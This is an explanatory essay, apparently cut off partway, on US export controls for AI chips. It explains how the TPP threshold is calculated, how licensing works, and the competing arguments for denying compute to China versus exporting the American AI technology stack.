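# Denying Compute or Exporting the Technology Stack: The Two Logics of US AI Chip Export Controls

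## What the chip controls restrict and how they are measured

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before sending the most powerful AI processors to certain countries, above all China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first rules in October 2022 and has revised them every year since. The rules were first aimed at Chinese military computing and surveillance, but they now also cover chips made in Taiwanese factories, buyers in Malaysia and Brazil, and data centers that only rent out their machines.

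Two conflicting ideas have driven changes to the chip controls. One is that the United States should keep its rivals from getting the computing power behind advanced AI ("compute"). The other is that it should get as much of the world as possible to build on American chips and models. Much of the disagreement is about how fast a chip is, how many chips a buyer may have, and how many chips it takes to make a difference.

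### What an AI chip does and who makes it

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and both training and running it consist mostly of multiplying arrays of numbers. Most of those multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip that can do thousands at once is much faster than an ordinary processor. The graphics processing unit, or GPU, is such a chip, originally built to draw video game graphics. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the Californian company that dominates the market, adapted it for AI. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits called tensor cores. Each of the first tensor cores could multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps in a single tick of the chip's clock.

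An AI chip's performance depends on how quickly it can move a model's weights from memory to the processor, as well as how quickly it does arithmetic. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data very quickly. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think tank report that leans firmly against selling, gives the rule of thumb that arithmetic speed usually limits training, while memory speed usually limits inference, or running a finished model.

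Training and running large AI models requires many chips. A large model might take roughly 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, does about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, so a single H100 at full speed would need some 1,600 years. Ten thousand of them would need about two months, and in practice longer, because chips in a cluster spend part of their time waiting for data. Inference, or running the trained model, also takes multiple chips. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills the memory of 13 H100s, and a popular service needs many copies of the model. As of June 2025, according to the Institute for Progress, the "Colossus" fleet of Elon Musk's company xAI held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (the same processor with more and better memory) and 30,000 of a newer chip.

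Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs has doubled about every 17 months, but they cite estimates that the computing demands of large models double every six to ten months. Developers make up the difference by buying more chips, so the clusters haven't shrunk even though chips have become faster.

Very few companies can make these products. Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. AMD, Nvidia's nearest American competitor, also relies on TSMC. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance gap, but not by enough to threaten Nvidia's hold on the market, which also rests on CUDA, the software that most AI programmers already use. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest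 circuits. Most high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Because the supply chain is so narrow, a regulator can restrict it at several points. The October 2022 rule covered both finished chips and the equipment for making them, because a country that can't buy advanced chips may try to produce its own, as the Bureau of Industry and Security later explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). That rule, issued in December 2024, added high-bandwidth memory to the controlled items.

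### How an export licence works

The Commerce Control List gives every controlled item a number and a technical description. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. If a product fits the description, the exporter next checks its destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China, while D:1 and D:4 contain others that raise national-security or missile-technology concerns. The 2022 rule dealt with China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) required a licence for all three groups, except for countries that also belong to either of two favoured groups.

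Controls based only on destination would be easy to evade, so the rules also depend on the end user, meaning whoever will finally hold the item. BIS names some end users on the Entity List, a register of organisations it considers a risk. Others are covered by a headquarters test, which also dates from October 2023. Under this test, a controlled chip needs a licence anywhere in the world if the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Selling one to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore requires a licence.

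The controls also depend on end use. From the start, BIS required licences for certain items bound for a supercomputer in China, whoever owned it. Since November 2026, a further end-use control has applied to chips for data centers that rent out large amounts of computing to companies based in embargoed countries, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

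An exporter that needs a licence may still get one, depending on the review policy BIS has announced for that kind of case. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the applicant can show a reason for an exception. Under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless there is a reason to refuse. In case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts, with no presumption either way. In October 2023 BIS set a presumption of denial for D:5 countries, Macau and companies based in them, and a presumption of approval for most other destinations that needed a licence. Cambodia left D:5 in February 2026 but stayed in D:1, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). On the October 2023 terms, that moved Cambodian buyers from a presumption of denial to a presumption of approval.

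These labels matter even before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on an application, because companies don't file applications they expect it to deny. When BIS softened the policy for exporting some chips to China in January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) forecast 100 extra applications a year from that change alone.

A licence exception lets any exporter who meets its conditions make certain shipments without applying for a licence. The October 2023 rule created one called Notified Advanced Computing, which covers data-center chips somewhat below the top level and the most powerful gaming chips. The seller must notify BIS before some of these exports.

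The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to chips that never enter the United States, such as an H100 shipped from a Taiwanese factory directly to a buyer in another country. Under the rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over certain goods made abroad if American technology, software or tools went into making them. BIS writes separate versions for particular combinations of item, destination, end user or end use, and in October 2022 it added two, for advanced computing items and for supercomputers. A chip that TSMC makes with American equipment can therefore need an American licence to go to China, even if a Chinese company designed it.

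BIS has enforced the rule against companies outside the United States. In June 2026 it fined the German engineering group Bosch about $36 million under an older version aimed at the Chinese company Huawei. Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had used American-derived equipment and components to make sensors and software in Germany, and Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS partly blamed a compliance team too small to keep up with the rule. Complaints about complexity date back to the first round of public comments on the October 2022 rule, when one company or trade group told BIS that only a small circle of specialists could fully understand it. BIS disagreed, but then simplified the calculation for chips.

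### Total processing performance

To control "advanced" chips, a rule needs a number that separates them from the rest. BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP, which the October 2023 rule defines like this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second at its theoretical peak, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Manufacturers have usually already doubled the figure in their data sheets, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, and the formula includes it because chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. A chip that does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16 gets the same TPP either way. Where different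 bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts. If a chip has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of their scores.

There is one trap in the data sheets. NVIDIA lists the standard server version of the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers, each with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page for the university's own computing cluster, explains the asterisk: the figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data, and without it they fall by half. BIS wants the figures without it. So the sum is:

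- at 16 bits, 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- at 8 bits, 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

An H100 therefore has a TPP of about 15,800. Without the halving, the figure would be nearly 32,000, and every threshold would seem to allow half as much performance as it does.

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that were fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed but had slower links, and sold them in China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed and added one of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced silicon. The strictest category now covers chips rated at 4,800 TPP or more, less than a third of an H100's rating, and chips rated as low as 1,600 TPP if their density is 5.92 or more. The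 density test addresses buyers who would use many small, efficient chips in place of a few large ones. A lower category covers chips in between. A data-center chip rated at 2,400 TPP avoids both categories only if it spreads that performance over more than 1,500 square millimetres, far more than today's tools can print as a single piece.

With the H20, a cut-down version of the H100, Nvidia tried to build the best chip that the thresholds would allow.

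With the H100 as a yardstick, the main thresholds come out as follows.

| Threshold | What it decides | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 TPP per chip, at a density of 5.92 or more | Strictest category for dense chips (October 2023) | 0.1 |
| 4,800 TPP per chip | Strictest category at any density (October 2023) | 0.3 |
| 21,000 TPP per chip | Chips below it may get case-by-case review for China (January 2026) | 1.3 |
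| 12,000,000 TPP in total | Computing that a data center may provide to firms based in embargoed countries before the end-use control applies (November 2026) | 758 |

The last figure is about half of one percent of the H100s in the Colossus fleet.

TPP measures theoretical peak performance and leaves out memory. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP, but its better memory makes it a stronger chip for inference. BIS has partly corrected for this in the January 2026 rule, which pairs its TPP limit with a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP can also overstate how useful the newest chips are. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia's B300 does three times as many operations at 4 bits as at 8, which makes its TPP 50 percent higher than it would be at 8 bits, yet most AI training in late 2025 probably did not use 4-bit arithmetic. TPP is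 good enough for counting chips of one generation but is less accurate across generations.

### Two logics

The chip controls apply nonproliferation to something that looks a lot like what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that has uses across the whole economy and keeps improving as those uses multiply. Electricity is the standard example. Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors hold a dangerous capability, usually by controlling an input that is hard to make, as governments do with enriched uranium. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, uses the language of nonproliferation when it describes the January 2025 rule as a framework to control the "global proliferation" of advanced AI.

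Compute denial is the policy of keeping advanced AI chips, and access to them, from a rival so that it cannot build or widely use frontier AI (the most capable current models). *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), addresses China's military modernisation, in particular "military-civil fusion", the Chinese strategy of removing the barriers between civilian research and the armed forces. If that strategy works as intended, chips sold to a civilian company may also reach the armed forces, which is why the controls cover commercial buyers. In later rules, BIS names the uses that concern it as cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the design of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. On this logic, the relevant measure is the gap between American and Chinese compute, which narrows when a chip is sold to China.

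Technology-stack export means selling partners American AI as a package of chips, data centers, cloud services, models and applications, so that they build on it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Miller & Chevalier, proposes to "meet global demand for AI by exporting its full AI technology stack" to countries that join an American alliance. The main measure for this policy is market share, which a competitor could gain when the US refuses a sale. This concern dates from the start of the controls. In the comments on the October 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the parts of the market that American companies had to leave.

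Between the two lies conditional sharing: supplying chips abroad in return for security, alignment and limits on quantity. And officials rarely choose one logic outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the United States, in a single sentence, to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology and to keeping sensitive technology from being used against it. ("Super intelligence" is simply the term that US agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order of September 2026.)

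The policy has moved in six main steps:

- **October 2022:** BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips, and for the equipment to make them, when they are bound for China.
- **October 2023:** BIS replaces the link-speed test with performance density, adds the headquarters test and extends the licence requirement to many more countries.
- **January 2025:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sets up worldwide licensing with country tiers and quantity caps.
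- **May 2025:** Two days before companies have to comply, BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and won't enforce it in the meantime.
- **January 2026:** BIS moves the H200 and similar chips, when bound for China, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- **November 2026:** BIS brings remote access to chips under control and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

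## The case for denying advanced chips

Three weeks before BIS issued the first chip rules, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for US export controls. The United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, an approach Sullivan (2022) called a "sliding scale" in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. For technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

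Under a sliding scale, a regulator raises the export limit as American chips improve, so the rival can always buy chips that are slightly out of date. A regulator that wants the largest possible lead keeps the limit fixed, and the gap widens with each new generation. BIS has kept its 4,800 TPP threshold since October 2023, which fits Sullivan's policy. Its January 2026 decision to consider licences for H200 sales to China, when Nvidia already had a faster generation on the market, looks much like a return to the sliding scale.

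Sullivan also thought controls could hurt an adversary as well as hold it back. He said allied restrictions had forced Russia to use "chips from dishwashers" in its military equipment. This precedent for AI is weaker than it sounds, because the restrictions on Russia covered far more than AI chips, and the Russian army got around them by using dishwasher parts to keep fighting.

The argument for compute denial has four premises:

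1. The most capable AI takes enormous amounts of compute.
2. Governments can count chips and withhold them, because few companies make them. They can't do this with data or algorithms.
3. The most capable AI gives its owner a decisive advantage in war, cyberattack and weapons design.
4. That advantage is worth more than the chip sales the United States gives up.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has defended all four in a series of essays. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips, just as Nvidia would benefit from selling them more. Seyfferth (2026), in *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*, cites Bloomberg in reporting that OpenAI, which also competes with Chinese developers, backs the current push in Congress for tighter controls.

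### Better models need more compute

In late December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that came close to the best American models on some tasks and cost much less to train. A second model, R1, followed in January and drew far more public attention. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that chips mattered more, not less, as good models got cheaper.

Amodei started from scaling laws, the observation that models improve smoothly as developers use more compute to train them. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Better algorithms and hardware reduce the cost of reaching each level, he guessed by about fourfold a year. Developers still spend as much on training, or more, because smarter models are so valuable.

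On these figures, DeepSeek's low costs were unremarkable. A model as good as the American models of a year earlier should have cost about a quarter as much. Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute, which halves the expected cost again, to about an eighth. DeepSeek was also not short of hardware, if reports that it had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation were correct. Amodei estimated that the chips cost about $1 billion.

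This premise supports export controls only if scaling continues and efficiency gains reach both sides. If American and Chinese developers both become four times as efficient, the side with ten times the chips still has ten times the effective compute. But the compute needed for any fixed capability keeps falling. If it falls fourfold a year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 160 in three years. Denying compute can therefore preserve a relative lead while the gap in chips lasts, but it can't keep a particular capability from a rival for long.

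In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, designs a system of international controls on the assumption that scaling will continue. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Belfield thinks another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100s or their equivalent and five gigawatts of electricity. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be undermined if scaling stopped working, if algorithms improved so much that small clusters sufficed, or if developers learned to spread a training run across many sites, which would be harder for a government to find.

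### Why governments target the chips

Algorithms and data are information, and a developer who copies them takes nothing away from the original owner. A chip can only be in one place. This is why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips to enriched uranium and propose that governments keep track of them in a similar way. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.)

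Belfield thinks chips may be even easier to control than nuclear material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, restricts equipment that has both civilian and nuclear uses, and each item on its list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. These companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few governments can run the controls. The controls also leave most of the electronics trade alone, since state-of-the-art AI chips make up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. And a country gains little by stockpiling the chips, because they become outdated within a few years.

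Smuggling is a limited problem for this argument. Amodei doubts that the controls were meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but hiding $10 billion is hard and hiding $100 billion is harder. He estimates that a country will need millions of chips to compete at the frontier.

The comparison with uranium is weaker, however, because AI chips can be used over the internet. A company in Shenzhen can rent an H100 in Malaysia without the chip entering China. The export rules mostly allowed this until November 2026, when BIS closed part of the gap. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, said that the most advanced American AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That claim depends on what counts as "most advanced",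 since the H200 has been eligible for case-by-case approval since January.

The other difference is that a trained model is information, so a thief who steals its weights gets the result of all that compute on a few hard drives. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level likely to stop criminal gangs and insiders. Chip controls limit who can train a frontier model, but preventing others from obtaining one after it is trained requires good security and a decision not to publish the weights. A thief would still need chips to run the model at scale.

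### From better AI to military power

The third premise matters most to the argument and has the least direct evidence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei asks the reader to picture a data center as a country of 100 million geniuses. Its owner could assign 10 million of them to military strategy, 10 million to making drones, 10 million to weapons research, and so on. A nation even three years behind in AI might then resemble medieval swordsmen facing an army of Second World War marines.

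The obvious objection is that a country with nuclear weapons can destroy its attacker, so it doesn't need to match the attacker's drones. Amodei answers in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. Or it might win through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He concedes that none of this may prove feasible but says the stakes are too high to find out. How persuasive this argument for precaution is depends on the precaution's drawbacks.

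The evidence for cyberattack is stronger. Amodei cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities alarmed people responsible for banks and infrastructure, as proof that AI models now have strategic consequences for nations. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a supporter of controls, goes further. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), he claimed that advanced AI chips "drive everything taking place on the battlefields" in Iran, Russia and Ukraine, and that they shape decisions about using nuclear weapons. The battlefield claim is too strong. Amodei, who also supports controls, notes that most weapons used in Ukraine are not fully autonomous.

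How much a lead is worth also depends on whether it grows. Amodei expects each generation of AI to help design the next, so that the leader may pull further ahead and become very hard to catch. In that case, delaying a rival by even a year at the right moment could matter for decades. Otherwise, a one-year lead would not grow, and most armies take longer than a year to adopt a new weapon.

### Whether the lead is worth the sales

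According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, the Trump administration's new theory is that selling chips to China earns American companies billions, brings the Treasury a 25 percent tariff, and leaves less of the market to Chinese chipmakers. Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

Amodei's more careful argument is that chips sold now would help China when it matters most, while the revenue would be worth about the same at any time. China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he expects the decisive stage of AI development to fall within those years. The earlier essay gave 2026 or 2027 as the most likely date for AI that surpasses almost all people at almost everything.

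Amodei also wants the lead because a few years' advantage would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. In a February 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he argued that a neck-and-neck race would be more dangerous, since neither side could slow down without falling behind. The buffer only helps if somebody makes the leading companies use it to take more care. Amodei would do this through regulation and industry standards, but he admits that American policymakers have mostly rejected even modest proposals. Without such measures, American companies could use the time to race each other.

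Denial has a smaller benefit if powerful AI takes much longer to arrive. By Amodei's own account, it can't delay China by more than a few years, because after that China will make its own chips. He says he would oppose sales even on a longer timeline, since they wouldn't make China dependent on American hardware anyway. That position is consistent, but the United States would be giving up revenue for a delay that ended before the decisive period began.

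### The self-sufficiency objection

Critics say that the controls push China to build the chip industry the United States fears. Amodei replies in a footnote that the Chinese "are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another", so American sales would just help Chinese AI in the meantime. The footnote offers no evidence, but China's government had already made domestic chip production a national goal in its Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the October 2022 rule.

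However, Chinese chipmakers need customers as well as a determined government, and Chinese AI companies bought Nvidia's cut-down chips while they could. A ban gives Huawei buyers it would otherwise have had to win, along with their revenue and their feedback on what doesn't work. To answer the objection completely, supporters would have to show that Beijing was ready to push its companies onto domestic chips even with better American ones on sale.

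Supporters of denial have another answer, which is to withhold chipmaking equipment as well as chips. The MATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would tighten controls on that equipment. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), Mast said that China can't make its own advanced chips without foreign tools and probably won't be able to for years. Belfield, who accepts that controls encourage domestic production, also thought in 2024 that China was years if not decades from independence. If they are right, a chip ban creates a protected market that Chinese factories can't yet fill, but if equipment gets past the controls, the ban will help those factories fill it, as its critics say.

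### Denial, delay and limited deployment

People who want to "deny" China advanced AI may mean any of three things, and the same evidence can count as success under one meaning and failure under another.

The most ambitious aim is to keep China from ever reaching a given capability. A single Chinese model at that level would show that the controls had failed. Amodei came close to this position in January 2025, when he wrote that without millions of chips China would be shut out of powerful AI and the world would be "unipolar", though he added that this might be only temporary. Outright denial is the hardest of the three aims to defend, because the compute needed for any fixed capability keeps falling.

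A more modest aim is delay. The controls achieve it if Chinese models take longer to match American ones than they would have otherwise, but nobody can observe how long they would have taken without the controls. Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. That gap alone doesn't show whether the controls had worked, because with unlimited chips DeepSeek might have been two months behind or just as far behind as it was. By 2026 Amodei's aim was plainly delay.

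The remaining aim is to limit deployment, so that China can't run many copies of a frontier model even if it has one. At 13 H100s for each copy of a trillion-weight model, a country with a million H100s could run about 77,000 copies at once and a country with 50,000 could run about 3,800. Each copy can serve many users, but the ratio stays at 20 to 1. If AI agents are to do the work of researchers, hackers or soldiers, that ratio may matter more than which country has the slightly better model. The evidence for whether the controls achieve this aim is China's installed computing capacity, along with signs of scarcity such as high prices and limits on use. A Chinese model's high benchmark score is almost no evidence of how many copies China can run.

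Which chips to ban depends on whether the aim is only to stop China from training frontier models or also to limit deployment. The H20, Nvidia's cut-down chip for China, is poor at training but comparatively good at running finished models, so the case for banning it is strong only if the aim includes limiting deployment. Amodei wanted it banned. He worries less about large data centers in the Gulf than about China, because a government that seized one could run frontier AI at scale but couldn't advance the frontier.

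Supporters rarely say in advance which aim they want to be judged by. Amodei writes in another footnote that export controls "appear to mostly just work", but doesn't specify what they achieve. The case for controls becomes impossible to disprove if supporters justify new restrictions as denial and then, when a strong Chinese model appears, say the aim was always delay.

### Who should go without

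Supporters also disagree about whom to deny. Most members of Congress are targeting China, along with other adversaries. Amodei says the aim is to prevent Chinese military dominance and that everyone, including people in China, should benefit from AI in science and medicine. But the same chips can be used to design both drugs and weapons, so a ban also denies China those benefits unless it gets them some other way.

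Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the language of nonproliferation more literally than Congress does, but their nonproliferation policy aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, not to deny chips to China. They think Washington and Beijing share that goal. They rely on deterrence between the great powers, expecting that a state that sought AI dominance would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. Readers who cite the uranium comparison to support a China ban are using it for a different purpose.

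The two targets call for very different enforcement. Fifty thousand smuggled H100s hardly matter if the worry is a Chinese fleet of millions, but a terrorist group or a small hostile state could in theory use them to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. A policy against rogue actors must therefore track nearly every large shipment, wherever it goes.

Belfield calls the October 2022 controls the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" and proposes turning them into a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI, and members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met them. Countries that fell short could qualify later by meeting the standards. In principle this includes China, which Belfield says had no such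 path under the 2024 controls. He expects some resentment from countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, much as states without nuclear weapons resent those that have them.

A few writers would go further and stop every country, including the United States, from training the most compute-intensive models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would block any training run above a set amount of compute. One ceiling it mentions, 10^25 operations, is about half of what was used to train GPT-4. The proposal relies on many of the tools that China hawks favor, including export controls and chip tracking, but does not aim for an American lead.

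Amodei's 2026 position lies between Congress's and Belfield's. He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines freely among its members and withhold them from adversaries. Less democratic countries could join as they met its standards. He rejects spreading the American "technology stack" around the world, which he sees as applying trade policy to something closer to nuclear weapons, but his coalition would still spread a good deal of technology among its members.

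Congress has also combined denial with export promotion. Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to adversaries, and it also "anchors allies and partners to American AI systems", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, over the objections of David Sacks, the White House AI adviser. In July Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that by November Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren were alleging that Nvidia had received approval to export hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China, some to companies with reported military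 ties. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called for quick passage of OVERWATCH, MATCH and the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling.

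## The case for exporting the American technology stack

David Sacks, the White House adviser who objected to the OVERWATCH Act, judges the AI race by market share. At an event in Pittsburgh in July 2025, he said the United States would have won if American companies held, say, 80 percent of the AI market in five years. If Huawei held 80 percent, he said, it would mean "we did something very, very wrong", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. His colleague Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser on AI, also said that "the metric is market share" in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025).

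Sacks's 80 percent figure is reported as a share of two different things. In MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*, it refers to global compute, while in The Daily Wire's *China Makes Major Move To Challenge U.S. For Key Tech Dominance*, it is the share of the world that uses the American stack. A Brazilian data center full of Nvidia chips that runs a free Chinese model is a success on the first measure but at best a partial success on the second. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* avoids this ambiguity by scoring American and Chinese strength separately at each layer of the stack.

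The argument for exporting the stack comes from the software business, where Sacks made his career. A software company wins by getting other people to build on its product. Sacks complained that Biden's officials treated diffusion as a dirty word, when "diffusion, again, is how technology companies win". The argument relies on three separate mechanisms, lock-in, scale and pre-emption, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

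### How users get locked in

Programmers rarely write instructions for a GPU directly. Most use a toolkit such as PyTorch, which on Nvidia hardware passes the work to CUDA, software built for Nvidia's chips. As more people program this way, universities teach it, other developers write tools for it, and companies find it easier to hire people who know it. A company that later sees a cheaper chip has to weigh the saving against the work of switching. The Daily Wire notes that a customer leaving Huawei's cloud would have to rewrite code, move huge datasets and tune every system again. A customer leaving an American supplier faces the same work, so advocates care a great deal about which supplier a customer adopts first.

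Free software can lead users to buy American AI services. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, a think tank paper that supports the administration's export program, gives the example of LangChain, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. LangChain is free but defaults to OpenAI's paid interface, so its users tend to become OpenAI's customers.

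Technical standards work in a similar way. Around 2000 the European mobile phone standard, GSM, was competing with an American one, CDMA. The America First Policy Institute cites a judgement that CDMA was the better product, yet GSM had over 90 percent of the market by 2014 because more companies had adopted it. The example supports the institute's case less than it suggests, because GSM lasted for decades but the companies behind it lost their lead much sooner. Europe's own third-generation networks switched to a form of CDMA, and Nokia, which had prospered with GSM, lost its lead in phones soon after the iPhone appeared.

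### Foreign sales and the next generation of chips

Designing a chip costs a company about the same whether it sells a thousand or a million. Suppose a new generation costs $20 billion to develop. If the company sells a million chips at home, the development cost is $20,000 per chip. If it sells another million abroad, that drops to $10,000, and the company can cut its prices or spend the difference on the next design, while a rival shut out of those markets can't.

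American chipmakers depend on foreign customers. According to the America First Policy Institute, the United States accounted for 19.2 percent of world demand for semiconductors in 2024, while American companies had 50.4 percent of world sales. Without exports, they would lose more than 60 percent of their present sales even if they supplied every chip bought at home. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that smaller markets soon lead to less research, which leads to weakness later. It reports that Nvidia first estimated its losses from the controls at about $400 million, and cites outside estimates in the tens of billions for the whole industry.

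However, these figures cover all semiconductors, and the market for AI chips is unusual. The institute also reports that the five largest American builders of AI infrastructure have committed $660–690 billion to it for 2026. Domestic customers like these give Nvidia plenty of money for research. And if factories can't make enough chips to meet demand, Nvidia can sell a chip barred from one country to a buyer in another, with little or no loss of revenue. The scale argument is therefore weak during a shortage, but becomes strong when supply catches up with demand or if American spending falls.

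The argument is stronger when it considers China's revenue as well as America's. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* (2025) warns that if Chinese companies captured the world market, they would use the enormous revenue and data they gained to out-innovate American companies. By this reasoning, even a sale that Nvidia doesn't need is worth making, but only if the money would otherwise have gone to Huawei.

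### Who fills an empty market

The pre-emption argument is that if Washington refuses to supply a government that wants a data center, or takes too long, a Chinese supplier will step in and lock-in will then keep the customer from coming back. Sacks thinks the United States has a limited time to act. In Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, he said Americans would regret it if they didn't "saturate the global demand while we have this market to ourselves".

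Changing access rules may drive buyers away even without an outright refusal. Muhaj and Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, point out that governments in emerging markets plan their digital infrastructure over several years and won't build it around a supplier whose rules keep changing. A late 2024 survey of the debate by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, mentions commercial satellites as a precedent. US controls on satellite exports may have helped rival space industries grow at the expense of America's market share.

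China has had few advanced chips to spare. The Carnegie Endowment thought Beijing unlikely to export them while it couldn't make enough for itself, and the America First Policy Institute, writing in 2026, still describes Chinese output as so small that every chip exported is one fewer at home. A country that America turns away may therefore have no other supplier at scale. However, the Carnegie Endowment expected China to become competitive first in inference, since running a finished model may not need the best chips. China would do this by offering governments a local data center when American companies offered only a remote one. The Foundation for American Innovation cites reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches 60 percent of an H100's performance on everyday inference.

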